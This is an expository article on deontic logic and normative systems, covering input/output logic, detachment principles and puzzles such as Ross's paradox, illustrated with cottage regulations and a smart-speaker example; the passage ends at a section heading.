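# Normative systems: representing obligations, permissions and institutional facts

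## Norms, obligations and normative systems

A normative system is a set of explicit conditional norms, which are rules that attach a consequence to a condition. Tenancy rules, traffic codes, the statutes of a chess club and a list of moral principles can all take this form. Given the facts of a situation, the system yields conclusions about what people must do, what they may do, and what legal or social standing things have, such as that a paper is a contract or that a person owns a house. The subject belongs to deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition (from the Greek *déon*, what is binding). Most deontic logicians since the 1950s have studied sentences of the form "it is obligatory that p". Those who work with normative systems include the code itself in the theory and ask which such sentences hold given the code and the facts.

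### Norms and what follows from them

Suppose a holiday park has a rule, or norm, that "if there is a dog, there must be a fence". The norm is in force on every plot, but only tenants who keep a dog have an obligation to put up a fence. If a tenant's dog goes, that obligation lapses, though the norm remains in force.

Logicians write the norm as a pair (d, f), with the condition first and the consequence second. The set of facts taken as given is the context, K. When d belongs to K, the norm yields the obligation to have a fence, written Of. Deriving an obligation from a norm and a context is called detachment. An unconditional norm has the condition ⊤, a sentence that is always true, so (⊤, x) makes x obligatory in every context. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), which models each party with a say in a machine's conduct as a normative system, notes that some deontic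 logicians use "norm" and "conditional obligation" interchangeably. It credits the logician David Makinson with separating norms from obligations in a 1999 paper.

The pair differs from the "if … then" of ordinary logic. On a plot with a dog and no fence, the ordinary conditional "if dog, then fence" is false, whereas the norm is violated but remains in force. The ordinary conditional, combined with the absence of a fence, also implies that there is no dog. This conclusion does not follow from the norm and a missing fence.

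The three kinds of norms share the same form. A regulative norm makes something obligatory under a condition, as the fence rule does. A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another, which the philosopher John Searle's standard formula expresses as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a signature at the bottom of a page of terms counts as a contract. A permissive norm explicitly permits something, often as an exception to an obligation. Liao and colleagues give the example of a professional who must keep clients' confidences but may break them when a client is a threat to someone.

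Four kinds of statement describe a situation: brute facts, institutional facts, obligations and permissions. A brute fact, such as there being ink on the paper or a dog in the garden, holds without any norm. An institutional fact, such as the existence of a contract, holds only by virtue of a constitutive norm. Regulative norms yield obligations, and permissive norms yield permissions. Whoever writes the system partly decides where the border between brute and institutional facts lies. In the running example of Liao and colleagues, a smart speaker in a private home overhears what may be preparations for a crime. Whether the recording legally amounts to a threat is an institutional matter, as they acknowledge in a footnote, but they enter it as a brute fact to keep the example short.

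### Can a norm be a premise?

In 1938 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised a puzzle, now called Jørgensen's dilemma, that challenges any attempt to represent norms in logic. In a valid inference, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. But "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, and a statute or a promise seems no different. So a norm cannot be a premise or a conclusion, and two norms cannot contradict each other in the usual sense. Yet people regularly reason with norms, and "Keep your promises; this is a promise; so keep this one" looks like as good an argument as any.

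One way out is to hold that norms are true or false. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, reports that Georges Kalinowski held this view because people without philosophical training treat moral and legal norms as true or false. Hansen also notes that the philosophical consensus is against this view, and that the opposition can be traced back to Aristotle, who distinguished requests from assertions because requests are neither true nor false. Ordinary talk is weak evidence for Kalinowski's view, since someone who says it is true that you must drive on the left may only be correctly reporting what British law requires.

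That suggests a better solution, which is to separate norms from reports about them. "John ought to leave the room", read as a report of what the norms in force require of John, is true if somebody with authority ordered him out and false otherwise. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, call such reports normative statements. Few philosophers would dispute the distinction. Makinson, quoted by van der Torre and Hansen (2008) in *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic*, complained that deontic logicians accepted it but ignored it in their work. They applied "not" and "and" to norms and assigned norms truth values in possible worlds. He thought it a fundamental problem of the field to rebuild deontic logic on the assumption that norms have no truth values.

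### Alchourrón and Bulygin

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine philosophers of law Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used logic to analyze legal codes. Liao and colleagues trace this approach to Alfred Tarski's theory of deductive systems, in which a mathematical theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. In 1971 Alchourrón and Bulygin took norms to be abstract entities much like propositions but with prescriptive meaning, so norms could stand in logical relations to one another. They later named this view the hyletic conception.

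Ten years later, they tried out the rival view, the expressive conception of norms, in an essay in Hilpinen's collection *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981). On this view, a norm results when someone uses a sentence to command. A speaker can take the proposition that Peter puts the book on the table and assert it, ask about it, or order it. Commanding is a way of using the proposition and adds nothing to its meaning. Guastini, in *Two conceptions of norms*, describes the contrast as one between semantics and pragmatics. If commands are acts, there can be no logic of norms, because one event does not logically imply another.

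Alchourrón and Bulygin showed that logic can still determine what a set of commands makes obligatory. Their example, borrowed from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a country whose absolute monarch, Rex, is the only legislator. Whenever Rex commands something, the content of the command goes into a set A. The members of A are ordinary descriptive propositions, such as that the taxes are paid or that the gates are shut. The normative system is Cn(A), the set of everything that follows from A by ordinary logic, and "p is obligatory in A" is true exactly when p belongs to Cn(A). If Rex commands only "p and q", p is also obligatory because it follows from "p and q". Similarly, a teacher who orders all the pupils out of the classroom has implicitly ordered John out, even if she does not know that he is there.

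New commands also interact with old ones. Suppose Rex first commands that the north gate or the south gate be open, and later that the north gate be shut. Neither command alone requires an open south gate, but the two together do. Adding a set B of commands to A therefore produces Cn(A + B), which is usually much larger than the union of Cn(A) and Cn(B). Legislators regularly encounter this when they add a clause to a long code.

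Makinson was struck by how the code is written in the 1981 essay. As Liao and colleagues quote him, an unconditional code is a pair N = (A, B) in which A and B contain purely boolean formulas, meaning sentences built from plain descriptions with "and", "or" and "not". A describes the states of affairs that the code requires, and B those that it explicitly permits. The word "ought" does not occur in the code; a state of affairs is required simply because the sentence describing it is in A. Makinson spoke of a "liberating effect" and called this a small but immensely significant step from an earlier sketch by Erik Stenius (1963). Because classical logic already handles every sentence in the code, logicians can begin without first working out what it means to negate a norm or to nest one "ought" inside another.

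The drawback of this liberty is that a code of this kind cannot contain a norm whose condition is itself a permission, such as "whoever is permitted to enter must sign the book". Liao and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist but consider them rare, and they keep to plain descriptions as conditions.

Alchourrón and Bulygin eventually doubted that the choice between the two conceptions mattered. They found the same distinctions in both, expressed in different vocabulary, and could think of no test that would decide between them. They suspected the choice was a matter of philosophical style.

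### Norms as rules

From a code of bare contents to a code of conditional norms is one further step, and Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took it in 2000 with input/output logic. A code is now a set G of pairs (a, x), and the facts go in at one end while the obligations come out at the other. In the simplest version, one takes everything that follows from the facts, collects the consequence x of every norm whose condition is now met, and then takes everything that follows from the collected consequences. The statement Ox is true, relative to G and the facts, exactly when x is in the output. (This is one of eight standard operations, which differ in how much reasoning they allow on the way through.)

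Jørgensen's dilemma does not arise here. Both a and x are descriptions with truth values, so classical logic may work on each of them. The pair (a, x) has no truth value and needs none, because nobody negates it, conjoins it with another pair or uses it as a premise. It is a rule for getting from a to x, and one can apply a rule without believing it to be true. The resulting statement Ox is true or false as a report on what the code requires in those circumstances. Pigozzi and van der Torre compare the logic to a secretarial assistant, which prepares the material before it goes into the machine and unpacks what comes out.

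The dilemma has probably been avoided rather than solved. In ordinary logic, a good inference never leads from truth to falsehood. That standard cannot be applied to rules without truth values, so logicians who disagree over whether one norm's consequence may trigger the next norm have to argue from examples and from the purpose of the code. Goranko (2020) holds that whether and how formal logic applies to normative reasoning still has no definitive answer. He finds it telling that Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 paper founded modern deontic logic, published another paper forty years later titled "Is there a logic of norms?".

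### Standard deontic logic and the letter

The normative-systems approach opposes a tradition that began with von Wright's 1951 paper. Von Wright noticed that obligation behaves much like necessity, and permission like possibility. Something is necessary when its opposite is not possible, and obligatory when its opposite is not permissible. Logicians already had a well-developed logic of necessity, called modal logic, and could carry most of it over to obligation.

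The result, after some tidying by others, is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It adds to ordinary propositional logic an operator O, "it is obligatory that", and two axioms (the label K has nothing to do with the context K):

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- **D:** ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). No proposition is obligatory together with its negation.

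The two rules of inference are modus ponens, which leads from p and p → q to q, and necessitation, which leads from any theorem p to Op, so that whatever is logically guaranteed is also obligatory. "Forbidden" is short for O¬p, and "permitted" for ¬O¬p. The formulas are interpreted using possible worlds. Each world has at least one ideal alternative, a world where everything is as it ought to be, and Op is true in a world when p holds in all of that world's ideal alternatives. Axiom D holds because there is always at least one ideal alternative, and p and its negation cannot both hold there. Op does not imply p, as it would if O meant "necessarily", because people do not always do what they ought.

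SDL is about as simple as a theory of obligation could be, and Pigozzi and van der Torre call it unusually elegant. However, it contains no norms, so it relates obligations to one another without representing where they come from. It also has some strange theorems. The best known goes back to the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross in 1941. Let p be "the letter is mailed" and q be "the letter is burned".

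1. p → (p ∨ q) is a truth of logic: if the letter is mailed, then it is mailed or burned.
2. By necessitation, O(p → (p ∨ q)).
3. By axiom K, Op → O(p ∨ q).

So if you ought to mail the letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. Anyone who burns the letter has then done something they ought to do, which is absurd.

Von Wright himself came to think that such puzzles counted against the analogy between obligation and necessity. In his essay in Hilpinen's collection, he traced Ross's letter paradox and two related ones to the principle that whoever ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Without that principle, none of the three arises. He granted that modal logic has its own paradoxes, but he thought the clash with intuition was much more serious in deontic logic, and his doubts had grown the longer he thought about norms.

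Defenders of the modal approach usually reply that SDL is a deliberate simplification and that the problem comes from the English word "or". In conversation, "mail it or burn it" offers a choice, but in SDL, O(p ∨ q) means only that the letter is mailed or burned in every ideal world, which is true if it is mailed in every ideal world. The original obligation still holds, so whoever burns the letter violates Op. The derived sentence is not false, though it is weak and would be misleading to say aloud.

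This defence seems good enough against Ross's letter example alone. Abandoning a theory over that example would be odd, particularly as the rival does not automatically do better. Both Rex's system Cn(A) and the simplest output operation are closed under logical consequence, so if either yields "the letter is mailed", it also yields "the letter is mailed or burned".

More modestly, an explicit code lets one see which definition of obligation produces a puzzling result, and choose another. Van der Torre and Hansen start from a set I of required contents and define "A is obligatory" in progressively broader ways. If A must be logically equivalent to some member of I, Ross's inference fails, because "mailed or burned" is not equivalent to "mailed". If some member of I need only imply A, the inference goes through. If A need only follow from the members of I taken together, and I is consistent,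 the result is exactly SDL. SDL builds in this consistency as axiom D, but real codes are often inconsistent.

The two approaches are also compatible in practice. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) builds normative systems on top of whichever deontic logic suits the purpose, including modal ones.

### From tables to rules

Liao and colleagues first represent desirable behaviour in a table, which needs no logic. For the smart speaker, each row is a situation and the columns are "alert the authorities", "alert the household" and "no alert". Anyone with a view on the matter puts a cross in each row, and each row is then a norm that says what to do in that situation. A judge who maps bodies of evidence to verdicts uses the same kind of table. The person filling it in does not have to state any principles, or even have any.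 The Moral Machine experiment collected moral views in this form by showing people on the web a series of dilemmas and asking them to pick one of two outcomes. But someone has to fix the list of situations beforehand and keep it short, and the table gives no guidance on a situation that is not on it.

The next step is to use two tables. The first contains constitutive norms, which relate situations to features such as ownership, privacy or blasphemy. The second contains regulative norms, which relate features to verdicts. Liao and colleagues note that the idea is often attributed to Ross (the Ross of the letter, in a 1957 paper). Suppose there are twenty ways of coming to own something and five things that owners must do. A single table needs a hundred entries to connect each way with each duty. With "owner" as a feature in between, only twenty-five are needed, and when the legislature creates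 a twenty-first way of acquiring property, it adds one entry instead of five. Several parties can also share a list of features while disagreeing about the verdicts. However, this approach loses detail, because two situations with the same features must receive the same verdict, however different they are otherwise. A further table can hold the exceptions, which are the permissive norms.

Rules go further by replacing rows with formulas. With ten features, each present or absent, a complete table has 1,024 rows. The rule "if features 1 and 2 are present, alert the authorities" covers 256 of them in one line, because it leaves out the eight features that make no difference. An "or" in the condition can cover more rows. A set of rules can therefore be much shorter than a full table, but two rules can cover the same row and give different verdicts, which cannot happen in a table with one cross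 per row. Rules written for the general case also have exceptions, so learning a new fact may require withdrawing a conclusion. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning. Ordinary deductive logic does not allow for it, because extra premises never remove a conclusion.

Liao and colleagues define a normative system as a triple of a language, a contrariness function and a set of norms. The language contains basic sentences and their negations. The contrariness function lists the sentences that conflict with each sentence, including conflicts other than plain negation. In the smart speaker example, protecting users' privacy is listed as contrary to reporting a threat. The relation need not be symmetric, and here reporting a threat is not listed as contrary to protecting privacy. Each norm has one or more conditions, a single consequence, and a tag that marks it as regulative, constitutive or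 permissive.

### The cottage regulations

*Abstract Normative Systems* (Colombo Tosatto, Boella and colleagues, 2012) simplifies the definition further. It starts with a finite set of basic elements, then adds ⊤ and an opposite for each basic element, written with ¬. A norm is an arrow from one element to another, and the system is a diagram of these arrows. The language has no "and" or "or", so Ross's puzzle cannot be stated in it. A context is any set of elements that includes ⊤.

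The example is a set of ten norms for holiday cottages, related to the cottage regulations that Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot made a standard test case in deontic logic. The first two duties apply to a person living in a cottage, so both have the condition c.

| Norm | In symbols | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| An electronically signed cottage contract counts as a legal cottage contract | (e, l) | constitutive |
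| A legal cottage contract counts as owning the cottage | (l, o) | constitutive |
| If there is a cottage, there must be no dog | (c, ¬d) | regulative |
| If there is a cottage, there must be no fence | (c, ¬f) | regulative |
| If there is a dog, there must be a fence | (d, f) | regulative |
| If there is a fence, it must be white | (f, w) | regulative |
| Someone who owns a cottage must have an identity card | (o, i) | regulative |
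| Someone who does not own a cottage must have an identity card | (¬o, i) | regulative |
| Someone who has an identity card must keep it with them | (i, k) | regulative |
| Someone who owns a cottage may sell it | (o, s) | permissive |

In the context that Colombo Tosatto and colleagues consider, someone has signed the contract electronically and there is a cottage and a dog, so K = {⊤, e, c, d}. These facts alone meet the conditions of four norms. The signature makes the contract legal. The cottage creates an obligation to have no dog, which is already violated, and an obligation to have no fence, while the dog creates an obligation to have a fence. Whether the buyer also owns the cottage, and so may sell it, depends on a further step. The norm (l, o) requires a legal contract, which is not among the given facts and follows only from the norm about the signature.

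## How obligations are detached from norms

Whether the cottage buyer is an owner depends on whether the conclusion of one norm can meet the condition of another. The same question arises for duties. Suppose a dog on the plot makes a fence obligatory, any fence must be white, and there is a dog but no fence yet. Logicians disagree about whether the tenant already has a duty to put up a white fence. They also disagree about two other ways of deriving more from a set of norms than applying each norm once to the facts would give.

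### A single step

Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, define factual detachment strictly. If (a, x) is one of the norms and the context consists of exactly a, then x is obligatory. For example, (metro, ticket) is the norm that anyone who travels by metro must have a ticket. In the context {metro}, the output contains "ticket".

The basic rule detaches the obligation x from a norm (a, x) only when the context matches the condition a exactly. Most systems detach x whenever the facts imply a, so a norm that requires metro passengers to have a ticket also applies to a passenger who travels on a Tuesday. Even the basic rule can produce conflicting obligations. If the code contains both (a, x) and (a, ¬x), then both x and ¬x are detached in context a, because there is no check at this stage that anyone could fulfil all the resulting obligations.

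The simplest operation of input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre call simple-minded output, surrounds this step with ordinary logic:

out₁(G, K) = Cn(G(Cn(K)))

Here G(…) stands for the consequences of all the norms whose conditions are among the sentences in the brackets. The cottage diagram contains no "and" or "or", so Cn is not needed and the formula simplifies to G(K), which one finds by starting from the elements in the context and following every arrow for one step.

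Under this operation, a new fact can add obligations but can never remove one. Real norms have exceptions, so the operation is not enough by itself, but Parent and van der Torre think logicians should build the methods for handling exceptions on top of operations of this kind.

### The identity card

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues use three of the cottage norms to distinguish the standard operations. The norms (o, i) and (¬o, i) require owners and non-owners to have an identity card, and (i, k) requires anyone who has a card to carry it.

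Suppose first that we don't know who owns the cottage, perhaps because the contract is in dispute, so K contains only ⊤. Simple-minded output then gives nothing, since neither o nor ¬o is in the context. That seems wrong, because the buyer needs a card either way.

Basic output, out₂, corrects this with reasoning by cases. One extends the context in every possible way to a complete one, which for each basic element contains the element, its opposite, or both. One then applies the norms to each complete context and keeps only what comes out every time. With the three elements o, i and k there are 27 complete contexts. (Colombo Tosatto and colleagues give the number as 64, but that is the count of all contexts, complete or not.) Eight of them are free of contradictory pairs:

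| Complete contexts | What the norms give |
|---|---|
| The four that contain i | i and k |
| The four that contain ¬i | i |

The contradictory contexts also give either i alone or i and k. Only i appears in every case, so the buyer must have a card. The contexts with ¬i describe people who ought to have a card but do not, and in those contexts carrying one is not obligatory.

Whether the buyer must also carry the card depends on deontic detachment, in which an obligation meets the condition of another norm. Reusable output, out₃, allows this by applying the norms to the context, adding the results to the context, and repeating until nothing new appears. If the buyer is known to be an owner, the first round gives i and the second gives k. If ownership is unknown, the first round gives nothing and the process stops.

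Reusable basic output, out₄, combines the two methods. It considers only complete contexts that already contain everything the norms yield from them. Each such context contains either o or ¬o, so it also contains i, and therefore k. The buyer must therefore have a card and carry it, whoever owns the cottage.

Each operation also has a throughput variant, which puts the facts themselves into the output. The full results, leaving out ⊤, are:

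| Operation | No facts | Fact: o | Throughput, no facts | Throughput, fact: o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | nothing | i | nothing | o, i |
| Basic | i | i | i | o, i |
| Reusable | nothing | i, k | nothing | o, i, k |
| Reusable basic | i, k | i, k | i, k | o, i, k |

Simple-minded output never gives more than any of the others, and reusable basic output never gives less. Basic and reusable output have no such fixed order, since basic output gives more than reusable output without facts but less with the fact o.

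### Facts that reappear as obligations

Throughput amounts to adding a norm (a, a) for every element a. If the last column of the table is read as a list of obligations, it then includes a duty to own the cottage. The buyer has this duty because he owns the cottage, which is an odd thing for a code to require. Makinson and van der Torre developed their theory in *Input/Output Logics* (2000) for processes in which inputs do not generally reappear among the outputs, and they had goals, preferences and beliefs in mind as well as conditional obligations.

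Throughput is more natural for beliefs than for obligations. Someone who draws tentative conclusions from evidence can keep both in a single set, as in Raymond Reiter's default logic. John Horty built a theory of obligation on Reiter's logic, and Colombo Tosatto and colleagues consider the resulting throughput a drawback.

Many older logics of conditional obligation have the same feature, because they include the theorem that a is obligatory given a. Their defenders dismiss it as a harmless borderline case. Parent and van der Torre reply that it gets in the way of representing violations. Suppose there must be no fence, but there is one. To record the violation, we need "no fence" to remain obligatory given the fence. But if "fence" is automatically obligatory given the fence, and obligations must be consistent, "no fence" cannot also be obligatory, so the obligation vanishes as soon as someone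 breaks it. This seems a serious fault, since a logic of obligation is mostly for reasoning about whether rules are kept or broken.

Liao and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake, inferring facts from obligations. A researcher who is obliged to review a paper should not conclude that she will review it. They compare this inference to wishful thinking.

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) counts seven distinct operations instead of eight for a full propositional language, because the throughput variants of basic and reusable basic output both collapse into classical logic. Both variants keep only what the outputs for all consistent and complete descriptions of a situation have in common. If the situation complies with all the norms, applying them adds nothing to its description. If it breaks a norm (a, x), the description contains ¬x and the norm supplies x. Throughput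 includes the description in the output, so the output contains a contradiction, which implies every sentence. An output that contains every sentence removes nothing from what the outputs have in common, so only the situations that comply with the norms affect the result.

The result is exactly what would follow from the facts if each norm (a, x) were an ordinary "if a then x". If a plot has no fence, we can then conclude that there is no dog, which is the inference that distinguishes norms from ordinary conditionals. In the identity-card example, basic throughput already gives k. In the diagrams of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, an element and its opposite together imply nothing else, so this does not happen and all eight operations remain distinct.

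Parent and van der Torre hold that something should count as obligatory only if it would follow in classical logic from the facts and the norms, with the norms read as ordinary conditionals. Without throughput, the four main operations usually yield much less than this limit allows.

### Rules for deriving pairs

There is a second way to describe each operation. Instead of computing the output for a given context, one derives new pairs from the pairs in the code, using a few rules:

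- **TOP:** the pair (⊤, ⊤) is always available.
- **Strengthening the input (SI):** from (a, x), derive (b, x) if b implies a. If metro passengers must have a ticket, metro passengers with luggage must have one.
- **Weakening the output (WO):** from (a, x), derive (a, y) if x implies y. This rule leads from mailing the letter to mailing or burning it.
- **AND:** from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x ∧ y).
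- **OR:** from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a ∨ b, x).
- **Cumulative transitivity (CT):** from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), derive (a, y).
- **Identity (ID):** the pair (a, a) is always available.

*Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) sets out which rules belong to which operation. In the formulas below, ∩ denotes the intersection of all the sets in the braces. A set V is complete if it fully describes a possible situation, containing, for each sentence, either it or its negation, or if V is the set of all sentences.

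| Operation | Output | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded, out₁ | Cn(G(Cn(K))) | TOP, SI, WO, AND |
| Basic, out₂ | ∩{Cn(G(V)) : K ⊆ V, V complete} | the same, with OR |
| Reusable, out₃ | ∩{Cn(G(B)) : K ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ G(B)} | the same, with CT |
| Reusable basic, out₄ | ∩{Cn(G(V)) : K ⊆ V ⊇ G(V), V complete} | the same, with OR and CT |

The throughput variants add ID. Pigozzi and van der Torre concede that the formula for out₂ may look merely technical, since nobody arguing by cases surveys every possible situation. They reply that a theory that permits reasoning by cases has to represent the cases somewhere.

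The diagrams need fewer rules because they have no connectives. SI leads only from (⊤, x) to (a, x), OR combines only a condition with its opposite, and plain transitivity (T), which leads from (a, x) and (x, y) to (a, y), replaces CT. For the identity card, OR combines (o, i) and (¬o, i) into (⊤, i), and T combines that with (i, k) into (⊤, k). Alternatively, T can be applied first to derive (o, k) and (¬o, k), which OR then combines into (⊤, k). The first derivation uses each norm once, while the second uses (i, k) twice but applies T only before OR. Makinson and van der Torre rely on properties like these in their completeness proofs.

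Those proofs show that x is in the output for the context {a} exactly when the pair (a, x) is derivable from G. The rules are therefore sound, because they derive only what the operation yields, and complete, because they derive all of it. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) restates the convention for a context K with any number of facts: x follows from K if (a, x) is derivable for some conjunction a of members of K, where the conjunction of no sentences counts as ⊤.

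Colombo Tosatto and colleagues cannot join facts in this way, so they state completeness differently. A norm is derivable exactly when adding it to the code would not change the output in any context. Under reusable basic output, enacting "everyone must carry an identity card", (⊤, k), would change nobody's obligations, so that norm is derivable.

Parent and van der Torre insist that a pair (a, x) on the last line of a derivation is only shorthand for the claim that x is in the output for a. On this reading, the derivation does not use norms as premises and conclusions, which Jørgensen's dilemma would make problematic. They admit that using this shorthand means treating every derived pair as a norm that one could add to the code without changing anything, which may be true of some branches of case law but is probably too strong as a general law about norms.

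The rules are also of little use for showing that something does not follow, as *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* points out about the original proof theory. Failing to find a derivation does not show that none exists, so one has to go back to the formulas or find a better calculus. Completeness also has no bearing on which of the operations is right for a given code.

### Factual or deontic detachment?

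Philosophers were arguing about that choice long before input/output logic. They worked with conditional obligations, O(x/a), which one reads as "if a, it ought to be that x". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all of them have treated an unconditional obligation Ox as a conditional one whose condition is always true, O(x/⊤). Two principles lead from the conditional form to the unconditional one:

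- **Factual detachment:** from a and O(x/a), infer Ox.
- **Deontic detachment:** from Oa and O(x/a), infer Ox.

In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer (1983) discuss two "detachment principles", a name they take from Patricia Greenspan's 1975 work on conditional oughts. They report that logics of conditional obligation differ over which of the two to accept. Accepting both leads to contradictory duties in Chisholm's paradox, in which a man ought to go to help his neighbours but will not.

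The most common semantics supports deontic detachment. It ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(x/a) is true when x holds in the best of the worlds where a holds. If a is obligatory, it holds in the best worlds overall. Those are then also the best worlds where a holds, so x holds in them and Ox follows. If a is merely true, the ranking does not change, and the best worlds overall may be worlds without a, so Ox does not follow even though the obligation's condition is met. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the main drawback of these logics. It is a large drawback because people mostly consult conditional rules to find out what to do once the condition holds.

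Unrestricted factual detachment can seem to yield false conclusions. Silk, in *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, considers the sentence "You ought to torture innocent people with thumbscrews". It is false, even as the conclusion of an argument whose premises are a conditional about what you ought to do if you want a certain thing and the claim that you want it. Silk argues that "ought" does detach, provided that we read it by the same standard in the premise and the conclusion. The conditional is about the means to an end, but the conclusion sounds monstrous because we hear it as a moral verdict. Explicit norms make these standards harder to confuse, because each obligation in the output is relative to a particular code G, and advice about torture as a means to an end belongs to a different code from the prohibition of torture.

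Greenspan proposed a solution based on time, which DeCew's *The Problem of Conditional Obligation* (1978) describes as a temporal restriction on statements of obligation. Under this proposal, a fact should trigger a conditional duty only once nobody can change that fact. While a person can still do what they ought to do, their failure is not yet settled, so the duties of those who have failed do not yet apply to them. Vorobej's dissertation *Conditional Obligation* (1983) rejects both this treatment and the unrestricted factual detachment that Peter Mott and Azizah al-Hibri had defended. Some of the puzzles do not involve time, which remains a difficulty for any solution that relies on it. In Prakken and Sergot's version, one rule forbids dogs and another requires a sign on any plot with a dog, and both can apply at the same moment.

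Input/output logic uses factual detachment, since all its operations apply norms to facts. Greenspan's idea still limits what may count as a fact, because Pigozzi and van der Torre describe the input as a condition that is unalterably true. Whoever fills in the context K therefore has to decide what is settled. Deontic detachment is optional. Reusable output combines both principles, so it can produce the contradictory duties that worried Loewer and Belzer. Makinson and van der Torre deal with these separately, in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), by setting aside norms whose output conflicts with the facts.

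### When an unfulfilled duty should count

Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss two of Makinson's examples, one in favour of deontic detachment and one against. In the favourable example, a publisher instructs authors to set the main text in 12 points if the text area is 25 by 15 centimetres, and to set the references in 10 points if the main text is in 12. An author whose text area is that size surely has to set the references in 10 points, even before choosing a font size for the main text.

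The unfavourable example comes from Sven Ove Hansson. John owes Peter $1,000. If John owes Peter the money, he must pay it, and if he pays, Peter must give him a receipt. These norms have the same form as the publisher's, but Peter does not have to write a receipt until John has paid.

Makinson saw that the examples differ in timing and in who bears the duty. Norms can be chained if each requires something "eventually" or "at the same time", but not if each requires something "within a short time", because several short times can add up to a long one. Chaining is also doubtful when different people bear the duties. He concluded that one may chain norms only if the same person bears every duty and time either plays no part or is specified in a way that permits chaining.

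Pigozzi and van der Torre turn the point about bearers into a procedure that assigns each action to the agent who controls it and computes each agent's obligations separately. Agents may reason from the facts and their own obligations, but may not assume that others will meet theirs. John's debt alone obliges John to pay, but does not oblige Peter to do anything. Suppose John has paid, and a further norm requires Peter to keep a copy if John pays and Peter writes a receipt. Peter must then write the receipt and keep a copy. The obligation to keep a copy follows because John's payment is already a fact and Peter assumes only his own compliance. The procedure fits the receipt example well, but it prevents agents from relying on other people's duties when working out their own, which a good deal of ordinary planning requires.

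Another solution changes what one derives. Parent and van der Torre compare three patterns for chaining norms. Two of them are plain and cumulative transitivity, which both end with the pair (a, y). The third is aggregative cumulative transitivity (ACT):

from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), derive (a, x ∧ y)

ACT keeps the intermediate duty in the conclusion. The tenant with a dog has a single obligation to put up a fence and have it white. John's debt leads to the obligation that John pays and Peter gives a receipt. Pigozzi and van der Torre find this less problematic than a separate duty to give a receipt, since it only describes how the exchange should ideally go.

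Keeping "x and y" together is useful only without WO. WO derives "y" from "x and y", so ACT combined with WO yields everything that CT does. Parent and van der Torre prefer to do without WO for this reason and because it causes trouble with conflicting norms. Dropping WO also removes Ross's letter paradox. The drawback is considerable, because a duty to do two things no longer includes a duty to do each of them. For example, a teacher who orders all the pupils out of the classroom has not thereby ordered John, one of the pupils, out.

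Refusing deontic detachment altogether would be simpler, and a system that only judges what people have already done could manage without it, but a system meant to guide people in advance should do better. Those who refuse it say that a norm with condition x does not apply until the agent has actually brought x about. If we ignore the rule that forbids fences at cottages, the tenant with the dog then has only one duty for now, which is to have a fence. He could fulfill it by putting up a green one, and he would be in violation of the code as soon as he finished.

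*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of norm, whereas much of the dispute has assumed that one logic must treat every norm in the same way. Norms with factual conditions ("if B is the case, D ought to be") draw only on the facts, while norms with deontic conditions ("if B ought to be the case, D ought to be") draw only on the obligations derived so far. The receipt norm is of the first kind and the norm about the references is of the second. The person who writes the code, rather than the logician, therefore decides how each norm is treated. This seems right, since only that person knows what the rule was for. Codes become longer, however, because a norm that should respond both to the fact and to the obligation has to appear twice.

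### The risks of reasoning by cases

Reasoning by cases has fewer critics. If you want to go to the beach when it rains and when it does not, you want to go to the beach. Lawyers argue this way. Without it, the buyer in the disputed sale would have no duty to get an identity card until a court decided who owned the cottage.

The standard counterexample comes from Richard Jeffrey. In the version that Parent and van der Torre analyse, a country ought to be disarmed if there will be a nuclear war, disarmed if there will be no war, and armed if there will be peace exactly when it is armed. These three norms seem consistent. But OR combines the first two into an unconditional duty to disarm, and SI extends that duty to every situation, including the one in which being armed keeps the peace. In that situation, the country ought to be both armed and disarmed.

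Parent and van der Torre argue that the error is applying the unconditional duty to that last situation. If the country is disarmed exactly when there is a war, then in war it is already disarmed, so it cannot violate the wartime norm. In peace it is armed, so it cannot comply with the peacetime norm. The original norms therefore give no reason to call being armed a violation in that situation. They add that the "exactly when" makes the example hard to interpret. Still, it shows a real danger in the argument for disarming, which treats war and peace as given although the choice between arming and disarming may decide which of them comes about.

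Reasoning by cases can also go wrong when someone does not know which case holds, even if their choice does not affect it. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane (2010) describe ten miners who are all trapped in shaft A or all trapped in shaft B as a flood approaches. There are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the shaft the miners are in saves all ten, and blocking the other kills them all. If nobody blocks either shaft, the water divides and only one miner dies. If the miners are in A, one ought to block A, and if they are in B, one ought to block B. Reasoning by cases therefore yields a duty to block one of the shafts, but someone who does not know where the miners are ought to block neither. Parent and van der Torre conclude that reasoning by cases may fail when the conditions concern what people know.

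Neither example undermines reasoning by cases about the identity card. Carrying a card does not change who owns the cottage, and learning who owns it would not change what the buyer ought to do. In the mine example, the two cases require different actions and agree only on the vague requirement to block one shaft or the other. Liao and colleagues let the system's designer decide whether to allow reasoning by cases. A careful designer would check, for each pair of norms that might be combined this way, whether the action could influence the condition and whether both norms require the same action.

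## Institutional facts and the obligations that depend on them

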